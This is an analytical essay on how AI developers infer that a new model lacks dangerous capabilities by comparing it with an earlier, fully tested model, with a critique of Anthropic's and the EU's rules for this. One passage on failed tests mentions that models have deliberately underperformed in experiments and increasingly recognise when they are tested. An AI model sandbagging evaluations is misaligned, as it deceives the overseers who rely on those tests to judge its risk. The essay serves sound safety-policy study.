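# Judging a new AI model's dangerous capabilities by comparison with a model already tested

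## How dangerous capabilities are tested, and why the tests are often incomplete

Before releasing a large AI model, developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Some of these tests run automatically, while others need specialists or groups of volunteers, and developers often release a model without having run them all. In place of the missing tests, a developer may point to an earlier model that went through the full set and was found to lack a dangerous capability. The developer then reasons that if the new model performs no better overall than the earlier one, it must lack that capability too.

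Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made this argument in May 2026 in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and results. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons capability. It held no sessions with outside experts and ran no trials with human participants, reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already gone through both.

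### From a threat to a test

An evaluation exists to inform a decision, so *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision and works out what to test. Its running example is an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system, and who worries that software developers at critical infrastructure might use it to attack their own employer. These developers can already program, so a test of general programming would be of little use to the official. The test should target the skill they lack, which is moving between machines inside a network while keeping malicious code running. It also needs a threshold, the level at which the capability counts as dangerous. Here that might be code that spreads through the network with a high chance of escaping standard security products. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while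 the test is being designed, because disagreement over its meaning is far more damaging once the results are in.

Developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies. When a model reaches one, the policy calls for a new risk analysis or stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team working on a new kind of weapon could use it in place of a world-leading specialist.

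Developers may add safeguards before they are sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples from 2025. OpenAI activated its safeguards for "High capability" models on GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not exclude the possibility that further testing would show the model was over the threshold. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. In practice, then, developers often have to show that a model is below a threshold, which they call ruling the threshold out.

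### Three examples

A common test in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and Anthropic considers a model notable if it matches them. Three Claude models from the spring of 2026 scored more than twice the expert average.

Cyber tests often borrow from capture-the-flag competitions, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover hidden text. Other tests use real software. Anthropic, for example, measures how often a model can turn flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview succeeded fully on 70.8% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 8.8%, according to a comparison in the trade publication R&D World.

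The danger in automated AI research is a system that could do the work of a top research team, or speed it up so much that other countries and institutions could not keep pace. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on five research-engineering tasks, and left out two more because of security concerns about internet access. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to replicate published machine-learning papers. Both examples come from a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, of the tests that eight developers reported for their 2025 models. Five of the eight reported no tests of AI research ability.

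### Benchmarks, experts and trials

All the tests just described are automated benchmarks, which are fixed tasks that software can give to any model and mark. These can be practical tasks as well as quizzes. In one test that Anthropic runs with the company Dyno Therapeutics, a model gets a small set of laboratory measurements, two hours of tool use and a graphics processor, and must design new RNA sequences. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. Once built, a benchmark costs little to repeat, and its scores can be compared because every model gets the same tasks. But Bengio and colleagues say that scores can mislead because models may find shortcuts in multiple-choice questions or may have seen the questions in training, and that benchmark results do not reliably predict what happens when real people use a model.

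In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model to find how far it could help with a harmful task. They can follow up a weak answer and change their approach, which a fixed set of tasks doesn't allow, and they can report details that a percentage score could hardly convey. For example, the chemists who probed Mythos Preview found that it was good at pulling together the scientific literature and would save an attacker time, but that it made careless reasoning errors that would lead to failure. But the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues note doubts about whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

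In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without the model, typically with ordinary internet access. The difference in performance between the groups is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Of the three kinds of test, the trial comes closest to answering the question that matters for policy, whether the model makes a dangerous person more capable. It is also the hardest to run well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that someone must watch the participants throughout, to collect data and keep them safe. Reliable results require many participants, and the experiments tend to be long. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*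 (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, organisations may resort to using their own employees or people with security clearances, and AI company staff are probably more technically adept than many of the attackers they represent.

A realistic trial of weapons-making could also breach national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers substitute harmless procedures of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The findings from these trials conflict. Bengio and colleagues report that older trials found small effects or none, mostly not statistically significant, but those trials had few participants and used models that are now out of date. A more recent trial by Anthropic found that AI substantially helped participants with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon.

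### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If a model completes a dangerous task once, under fair conditions, it can do that task. The main caution is that the task must have required the skill being tested. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a security flaw that already appeared in the training data. A model that exploits it may be repeating a known solution, so its success doesn't show that it can find new flaws.

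A failed test has many more possible explanations than a passed one. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to get a model's best performance, and weak elicitation can produce the same poor results as weak ability. Outside groups have reportedly found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured, by building better supporting software around them. Models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, and they increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

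Tests can also be graded incorrectly. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic attributes the zero mainly to a grading script that penalised a reasonable approach. If nobody had compared the two scores, the zero could have been mistaken for evidence of safety, though Anthropic does not rely on this test for its threshold decisions.

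A test can also miss a capability by chance. Anthropic sampled eight attempts per model on the RNA task. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it will fail eight independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which is still about 5% when *p* is 0.31. Eight failures therefore cannot exclude, at the usual 95% confidence, a model that succeeds almost a third of the time. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and both figures assume that the testers elicited the model's capabilities as well as an attacker would.

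Negative results are still useful evidence. A model that fails many varied tasks, despite good tools and help from capable people, is less likely to be dangerous than one whose capabilities nobody has tried hard to elicit. But deciding that a model is not dangerous remains a judgment, and that judgment gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

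### Why developers leave the testing unfinished

Money and people are the most obvious constraints. Public prices for weapons trials are hard to find, but interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggest how much more it can cost to test people than software. One researcher put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a neuroscience study of people using AI that was estimated to cost $300,000. These are two people's recollections, and neither study involved weapons. A laboratory weapons trial would probably cost at least as much as the neuroscience study, since it adds equipment, supervision and legal review. Bengio and colleagues describe such trials as rare and expensive. Anthropic also calls the red-teaming and uplift trials it left out for Opus 4.8 "resource-intensive", but says it left them out because the model does not go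 beyond Mythos Preview.

Release schedules leave little time for long tests. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to ARY News in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 as its most intelligent public AI model* (2026). Opus 4.8 followed six weeks later, on 28 May. It was compared with Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. Claude Opus 5 came eight weeks after Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it again describes a model "not more capable overall" than an earlier one, this time Claude Fable 5. A trial that takes a few months to recruit, run and analyse would report on a model that the company had already replaced. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has paid for a joint study of how much AI helps novices, but it had published no results by February 2026. Competition also discourages waiting, because a developer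 that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not.

Tests also become saturated, meaning that many models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation makes it especially hard to rule a capability out. A low score on a benchmark is some evidence that a model lacks the capability. Once models outscore experts, the benchmark no longer provides that evidence, although a high score does not prove that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic stopped reporting many of its automated AI research tasks after recent models passed the best human results on them. In biology, it has focused on new tests for CB-2 and left the older CB-1 tests largely unchanged, since it now applies CB-1 safeguards by default. That is a defensible use of limited effort, but it leaves a period when the old tests are no longer useful and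 the new ones are still in development.

Finally, a single model has many versions. Anthropic takes snapshots at several points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the public version would refuse to use. After release, models are fine-tuned further, often by other companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) considers it impractical to re-measure even computing power, a simple metric, for every fine-tuned version. Repeating an uplift trial for each one would be infeasible, so a developer has to choose which versions get the expensive tests.

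Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators facing a similar choice use the amount of computing power that went into training a model as a first filter. It is easy to calculate and roughly tracks ability, so it could pick out the models that need closer scrutiny. They did not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. Developers now have a more direct measure of ability, a general capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated statistically from results on many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

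The comparison argument relies more heavily on general performance than a first filter does, because it uses an overall comparison in place of a test that nobody ran. In this argument, the reference model is the earlier, fully tested model, and the new model is the one with gaps in its testing. If direct evaluation placed the reference model below a capability threshold, and the new model performs no better overall, can the developer conclude that the new model is below the threshold too?

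## The argument and its four premises

Those two facts are not enough. The developer must also show that general performance limits the dangerous capability, and that people will not use the new model in more dangerous conditions. Let R be the reference model, N the new model, G a model's general performance, D its level of the dangerous capability and T the capability threshold. In full, the comparison argument runs:

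1. Testers evaluated R well enough to show that D(R) is below T.
2. N's general performance is no higher than R's: G(N) ≤ G(R).
3. A model that is no better than R in general is no better, or not much better, at the dangerous task.
4. People will use N in conditions no more favourable to misuse than those the testers assumed for R.

Therefore D(N) is below T.

Anthropic (2026) made the argument for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in a few lines on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. Anthropic had found that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed below the company's higher thresholds for weapons and for automated research. Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most tests, "so the same conclusion applies to Sonnet 5.5". Those lines contain premises 1 and 2 but leave the other two unstated. Anthropic also had some evidence about Sonnet 5.5 itself,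 which struggled with long, open-ended research tasks in biology.

"Not much better" in premise 3 needs a limit. Let *e* be the largest amount by which a model no better than R in general could exceed R at the dangerous task. Premises 2 and 3 then give D(N) ≤ D(R) + *e*, and the conclusion follows only if *e* is smaller than R's headroom, T − D(R), which is its distance below the threshold. D also depends on a user's tools, time and access, so D(N) and D(R) must refer to the same conditions, which is the purpose of premise 4.

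The symbols suggest more precision than developers have. CB-2, for example, concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, and nobody has a scale for that. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical ones for risk. The inequalities still show what a developer would have to argue, even where the argument rests on judgment.

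Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Since nobody can test a model on real attacks, the developer replaces the claim "this model is poor at finding security flaws" with "this model failed a set of flaw-finding tasks". Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution, and it needs a supporting claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

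The comparison argument also substitutes one model for another, and premises 3 and 4 support that substitution. Premise 3 is demanding. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) write that a developer who has tested only some of the relevant capabilities must be confident that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. They also warn that ability often does not transfer straightforwardly between related tasks. A developer who relies on general performance is predicting from tests that may be even less closely related to the dangerous capabilities.

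### How the conclusion can fail

Suppose the danger is a break-in at a power company, and testers have built a copy of the company's network. A full attack has 20 stages, and experts agree that a model able to complete 12 of them is dangerous. R completed 6. On a general capability index R scores 150 and N scores 148. Nobody has run N on the network, so the developer argues by comparison that N is safe. (All these numbers are invented.)

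The test of R may have been poor. The developer had in mind a skilled attacker with good software, but the testers gave R clumsy tools that cut off every session after an hour. With proper tools, R would have completed 14 stages, and N, which is slightly weaker, would complete 13. The developer was right that N is no better than R, but both models are over the threshold.

Now suppose 6 is the right figure for R, but the developer ran the general benchmarks on an early snapshot of N. The finished model would score 160. Skill at breaking into networks rises with general ability in this case, and the finished N completes 13 stages. Premise 2 is false, and the other three are true.

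Premise 3 fails if the developer trained N on far more network security than R but on less law, history and medicine. N really does score 148, because its losses in the other subjects slightly outweigh its gains in security. It too completes 13 stages.

Finally, N could be weaker than R at everything, including attacks on networks. The testers assumed that people would use R in a chat window and copy each command by hand. In that setting, N would complete 5 stages. But the developer releases N with software that lets it run commands and retry after errors, which raises the number to 13. R would do even better with the same software, but no one had planned to offer R that way.

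The developer has the same evidence in all four cases: 6 stages for R, and index scores of 150 and 148. It would also have that evidence if N were harmless. The developer therefore can't tell from the comparison which situation it is in, and it needs other evidence for the premises, such as a review of how testers elicited R's abilities or a few direct tests of N.

The threshold also must not fall. Anthropic reworded CB-2 between its assessments of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and called the change a clarification. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the new wording raises the threshold, so a model below the new one might still reach the old one. That would be a problem if Anthropic had only tested Opus 4.8 against the new wording. But the comparison also uses R's earlier result. If Mythos Preview was below the old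 threshold and Opus 4.8 is no more capable, Opus 4.8 is below the old threshold too. A developer that lowered its threshold would have to assess R again.

### "No more capable" and "below the threshold"

Developers often move from "N is no more capable than R" to "N is below T" within a sentence or two, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.8. But either conclusion can be true when the other is false. If R completes 2 stages of the attack on the power company and N completes 5, N is much more capable than R but still well below the threshold of 12. If R completes 14 and N completes 13, N is no more capable than R but is over the threshold.

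Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below a threshold even though it could not rule out that the model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5.1, previously its strongest model at AI research. Opus 5.5 was level with or slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1 in that area, so Anthropic relied on direct evidence instead. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. If 85% is about right, a successor could improve by several points and still be clearly below the threshold.

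There may be much less room below the threshold in biology, given Anthropic's doubts about Claude Mythos 5 and CB-2. A month after Mythos 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which performed about as well on the automated tests for novel weapons and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was also below CB-2, citing additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area. That evidence is important because when R is close to the threshold, a small advantage for N could put N over it, so *e* has to be close to zero. A rough comparison is enough when R is far below the threshold. A developer that wants to use R as a reference should therefore report how far below the threshold it believes R is.

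If R is above the threshold, or the developer cannot tell whether it is, the comparison cannot show that N is below it. Anthropic, for example, says it is hard to be confident whether its recent models pass the CB-1 threshold, so showing that a new model is no more capable than they are would not rule out CB-1.

### Three versions of the second premise

"No more capable overall" may mean only that N has a lower overall score. On Anthropic's general capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. A model with a lower overall score can still score higher in some subjects, including the dangerous one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, scored well below Opus 5.5 on the index. Anthropic gave it only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons because it was not among the most advanced models. On one part of one test, predicting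 the properties of RNA sequences, it scored higher than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic adds that it had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences. The result shows that a model that is weaker overall can do better on a test chosen for its relevance to the danger, but it does not show that Haiku 5.5 is dangerous.

A stricter version requires N to score lower than R on every relevant test. Claude Sonnet 5 met this standard for AI research, where it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 proposes a similar standard, that the new model be at most as capable "on every relevant axis". This standard is right for claiming that N is no more capable than R, but it is stricter than necessary for showing that N is below a threshold when R was far below it.

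It is also a hard standard to meet, because test scores vary by chance. Suppose N is weaker than R and has a 90% chance of scoring lower on any one test. With ten independent tests, the chance that it scores lower on all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Nearly two times in three, the developer would have at least one exception to explain, even though N is weaker. Some of those explanations will be correct, but it's easy to find a reason to dismiss a result after seeing it. The developer can guard against this by deciding before testing which tests count and what would excuse an exception.

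The most permissive version lets N score higher than R by up to a margin *m*: G(N) ≤ G(R) + *m*. Some margin is reasonable, since two runs of the same model can produce different scores. But premise 3 then has to cover models slightly better than R, so *e* must also allow for that. The developer should state the size of the margin. Anthropic calls Opus 5's AI research abilities "comparable" to those of Mythos 5, for example, but readers cannot tell from that word how large a difference would still count as comparable.

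Margins can also add up. If a developer compares each model with the one before and allows 2 points each time, the fifth model could be 10 points above the last fully tested one even though every comparison passed. Comparing every model with the last fully tested one avoids this. Anthropic did not quite do that for Sonnet 5. It found the model "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and repeated its CB-2 conclusion for Opus 4.8, which was itself based on a comparison with Mythos Preview. There is little sign of upward drift in this case, since Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did not consistently reach the level of its Opus and Mythos models in the RNA tests.

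### The marginal-risk argument

A developer may instead argue that releasing N would make little difference because people can already get similar help elsewhere. This marginal-risk argument compares the world with N to the world without it, and does not depend on N lacking the dangerous capability. Suppose anyone can already download a model that completes 14 stages of the attack on the power company, and N completes 14 too. N is over the threshold, so the developer cannot use the comparison argument to clear it. The marginal-risk argument might still support releasing N, since an attacker would gain little from it.

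The two arguments can also differ in the opposite direction. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview but was, by Anthropic's account, its most capable model for general access. Ordinary customers could therefore get a more capable model from Anthropic than before, even though N was no more capable than R. Marginal risk depends on which models and other tools an attacker could already use, so a reference model that few people can access is a poor baseline for it.

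The date of the baseline matters too. If each release lets attackers complete one more stage, a developer who always compares N with the latest available model will find only a small change each time, even though attackers can complete ten more stages after ten releases. A fixed baseline shows the whole increase. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for chemical and biological weapons. It measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could achieve without frontier models, and gives the best models of 2023 as an example of what such a team would have. Under that rule, Anthropic could not dismiss a model's help with weapons just because last year's model gave the same help.

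### Precautionary inheritance

Developers also use similarity between models to add protection. In precautionary inheritance, a developer gives N the safeguards of a similar model without first proving that N needs them. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 5.5 for CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. On three automated tests related to CB-1, the model scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as Sonnet 5. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the same filters as Opus 5.

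Anthropic had also applied safeguards to earlier models as a precaution, including Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it could not easily say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 passed CB-1. It applied the safeguards anyway because Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated as a CB-1 model. These decisions do not prove that Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 5.5 could help someone make a weapon, and the safeguards do not require such proof.

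Anthropic compared Sonnet 5.5 with other models for two opposite purposes. For known weapons, it treated similarity to models with safeguards as a reason to add the same safeguards. It also took similarity to models below the threshold for novel weapons and automated research as a reason to conclude that Sonnet 5.5 was below it too.

A mistake in the first case leaves harmless users with filters they did not need, and biology filters can block legitimate research. But the people affected can complain, and the developer can loosen the filters. A mistake in the second case can leave a dangerous model without adequate protection, and the developer may learn of it only after an attack. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take back the copies that others have.

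A simple calculation shows how far this difference lowers the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that N is above the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected harm they would prevent if it were. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. A resemblance to a worrying model is easily enough to establish that. To leave the safeguards off, the developer would need evidence that *p* is below 0.1%, and a comparison between two general scores is unlikely to provide it. If the safeguards cost more or prevent less harm, *C*/*L* is higher and the case for adding them is weaker.

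Anthropic faced that trade-off with a broader set of biology safeguards, which it uses for Opus 5.5 and which also restricts research with both beneficial and harmful uses. It didn't apply them to Sonnet 5.5 because it estimated that the model's abilities with novel weapons were similar to or below those of Opus 5, and well below those of Opus 5.5. Researchers can therefore do more with Sonnet 5.5, but if the estimate is too low, the model could also give more help to someone trying to develop a new weapon.

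## Policies and rules that accept a comparison in place of full testing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union all have written rules that require less of a developer when a new model is similar to an earlier one. The rules differ widely in what they let the developer skip. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to skip the testing itself, while the EU's code mainly allows it to skip scrutiny by outsiders.

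### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required comprehensive testing for any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives two ways a model could qualify. Either its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation had built up. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

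Effective compute is the amount of computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles the computing power and switches to a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Developers can estimate it by training a series of models with a standard method and plotting performance against compute, which gives a curve *P* = *f*(*C*). If a new model N performs at level *P*(N), its effective compute is *f*⁻¹(*P*(N)), the amount of compute the standard method would have needed to match it.

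The curve also shows how much a fourfold increase in compute raises the score on a particular test. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 3 points. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so N could score almost 6 points more than R without needing full testing. The curve flattens near the top of the scale, where the same increase might add only one point. A saturated test is therefore a poor trigger for full testing, because a developer could easily mistake a large improvement for noise.

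The six-month condition covered gains made without a new training run. People find better prompts, build better tools and fine-tune a model for new purposes, all of which can make it more dangerous. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need testing again because its users had become better at getting results from it.

Under this rule, N could be clearly more capable than R and still be exempt from full testing. The rule is the permissive version of the second premise, with a margin of just under four times the effective compute, so it is safe only where R has enough headroom. It did avoid drift, because each model was compared with the last comprehensively tested one.

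### The release of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May after comprehensive testing. Anthropic decided that the update met neither condition. It did not publish an effective-compute figure for either model, so readers cannot check how close Opus 4.1 came to the fourfold limit.

Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, calling them voluntary, and printed the results next to those for Opus 4. Some of them were:

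| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | – |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | – |
| First long-form virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 | – |
| Second long-form virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 | – |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.993× | 2.837× | 4× |
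| Reinforcement learning on text | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |

The text gives sixteen pairs of overall scores. Opus 4.1 did better in eight and worse in eight, which is about what one would expect from two models of similar ability. Most of the lower scores were on AI research tasks, where Anthropic often reported the best result from several attempts. That result depends heavily on luck, so the lower scores on those tasks are weak evidence that the newer model was worse.

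The scores are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement. If the ranges on the creative biology test are 95% confidence intervals and the errors are independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.12 to a rise of about 0.14. Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.1 was an incremental update. On the software problems, however, Opus 4.1 was 2.6 problems short of the threshold, compared with 4.4 for Opus 4, so two more updates of the same size would have taken a model past it.

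The rule let Anthropic skip a good deal of work, including expert red-teaming sessions and uplift trials. Anthropic also left out tests that were already saturated, the second of its two sets of AI research tasks, and a survey of its staff about how they used the model. It arranged no new testing by government partners before release because it considered their assessments of Opus 4 still relevant.

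Anthropic also gave Opus 4.1 the same safeguards as Opus 4. At the time it grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, and Opus 4 had Level 3 protections as a precaution. The automated tests therefore concentrated on Level 4, which covered models that could substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme or do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. As with Sonnet 5.5 a year later, the resemblance to an earlier model supported both keeping the Level 3 safeguards and going without those of Level 4.

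### Anthropic's 2026 rule

Under a 2026 change to its rules, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The earlier rule required tests instead, and its trigger included a number. The new trigger has none. "Significantly" could mean a few points on a general capability index or a new kind of ability, and Anthropic decides which.

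The word "all" also matters, because Anthropic could compare models on overall ability or on ability in each dangerous subject. The second reading is safer because only it requires a new analysis of a model that is the best yet at biology but trails an earlier one overall.

The requirements for the reference model have also loosened. In 2025 it had to have undergone comprehensive assessment. Under the 2026 rule, Anthropic need only have analysed its risks publicly, and that analysis may itself be a comparison, as it was for Opus 4.8. If such a model can serve as the reference for the next one, the rule no longer prevents gradual drift as the earlier version did.

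The change is defensible. The fourfold limit was precise but arbitrary, and nobody had shown that a model gains little dangerous ability below it. A written analysis can cover changes that a compute figure doesn't reflect, such as new tools, and critics can examine it. But Anthropic now largely decides, case by case, whether an analysis includes new testing.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

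The EU's more detailed rule appears in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other chairs. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show the EU's AI Office their adherence to it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

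The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, from the most capable general-purpose models. Every provider must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A provider compares the models separately for each risk, so N might qualify as similar to R for cyberattacks but need the full process for biological weapons.

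R can serve as a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

1. R was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report on it delivered to the AI Office.
2. The provider knows enough about R's architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards and affordances, which are the tools and other resources it can use. The Code presumes this knowledge for a provider's own models. It also presumes it where the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including R's parameters.
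3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that R's risks are unacceptable.

N then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. After a search for possible risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which N could lead to the harm.
2. N scores no higher than R on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
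3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to think N is riskier.

The provider must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about its knowledge of R, the benchmark scores and the differences between the models.

The Code's conditions on R concern acceptable risk, so a model can meet them even if it has the dangerous capability. For example, R might be well over the threshold but have filters that block dangerous requests. The comparison argument could not use such a model, because the argument's first premise is that R is below the threshold. Under the Code, R could still be the reference, and N could qualify if its abilities were no greater than R's and its safeguards no weaker. The conclusion would be that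 N's risk is acceptable, but N could still be over the threshold.

The conditions on R are weakest for older models. A model released in June 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided nobody has good reason to think it unsafe. This exception is becoming less important because N must score no higher than R, and few leading models released now would score as low as one from early 2025. Small, cheap models could still use it.

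The Code is stricter about benchmarks than Anthropic's 2025 rule. It requires tests relevant to the particular risk, so a new model cannot qualify by having a lower average score. That could be a demanding standard for Opus 4.1. Opus 4 meets the first condition for a reference model because it was on the market before July 2025, but Opus 4.1 solved two more of the 35 cybersecurity challenges and did slightly better on several biology tests. To call Opus 4.1 similarly safe, Anthropic would have to argue that these differences were within a negligible margin of error or did not materially increase the risk. The two extra challenges might qualify, but the Code gives no number for "negligible" or "minor".

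The Code's two margins also have opposite effects. The margin of error allows N to score slightly above R, but the safety margin, which accounts for possible measurement error, suggests that N should score somewhat below R. With a test as imprecise as the creative biology questions, a cautious provider might want N to score 0.13 lower than R before trusting the comparison, while a permissive one might accept a score 0.05 higher as a tie. Both could claim to be following the text, and the AI Office would have to decide between them.

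A provider that has not looked for differences between the models might truthfully report that it knows of none. The Code limits this problem by requiring the provider to understand R well before using it and to search for N's risks before making the comparison. The Code also specifies that these comparisons are between single versions of models, so a provider cannot treat the low benchmark scores of an early snapshot and the safeguards of the final product as belonging to one model.

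If R later loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another reference or put N through everything it skipped. N can stay on the market in the meantime unless other parts of the Code require its withdrawal. Six months is a long time, because the provider may release several more models in that period and R may have lost its status over a newly discovered danger that N shares.

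### What the EU rule excuses

The largest exemption is from independent external evaluation. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a provider must normally have both its own staff and qualified outsiders test it. The outside testing is not required for a similarly safe or safer model. After releasing such a model, the provider also need not give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning or the version with the fewest safeguards.

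The other exemptions concern reporting. Providers normally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but not for a model that is similarly safe or safer for every risk they have identified. They also don't have to publish a summary of that model's report. If all of a provider's models are similarly safe or safer, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

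The AI Office still receives the full report on N, in which the provider must explain how R and N meet each condition. The list of exemptions does not include the provider's own evaluations. However, the Code seems to allow some reduction in this internal work, because it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the risk assessment when it describes what a provider must complete if R loses its status.

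This arrangement relies heavily on the AI Office. Outside evaluators are the most likely to notice that a provider chose easy benchmarks or overlooked a difference between the models, but they are no longer involved once the provider concludes that the models are similar. Without a published summary, other researchers may not learn that the provider made a comparison. The AI Office can challenge the comparison, but the model may be about to go on sale by the time the report arrives.

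Under a separate exemption from the Code's security requirements, a provider does not have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose parameters anyone can download. The downloadable model does not have to be safe. This exemption rests on a different principle, marginal risk, because thieves would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can already download for free.

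### How a company might write the rule down

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published sample language for companies that want to follow the Code. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer and follows the Code's conditions closely, with a few additions. For example, the developer would use monitoring after release and incident reports to decide whether R has become unsafe. It would also check for differences in how it deploys the two models, which matters for the fourth premise of the comparison argument.

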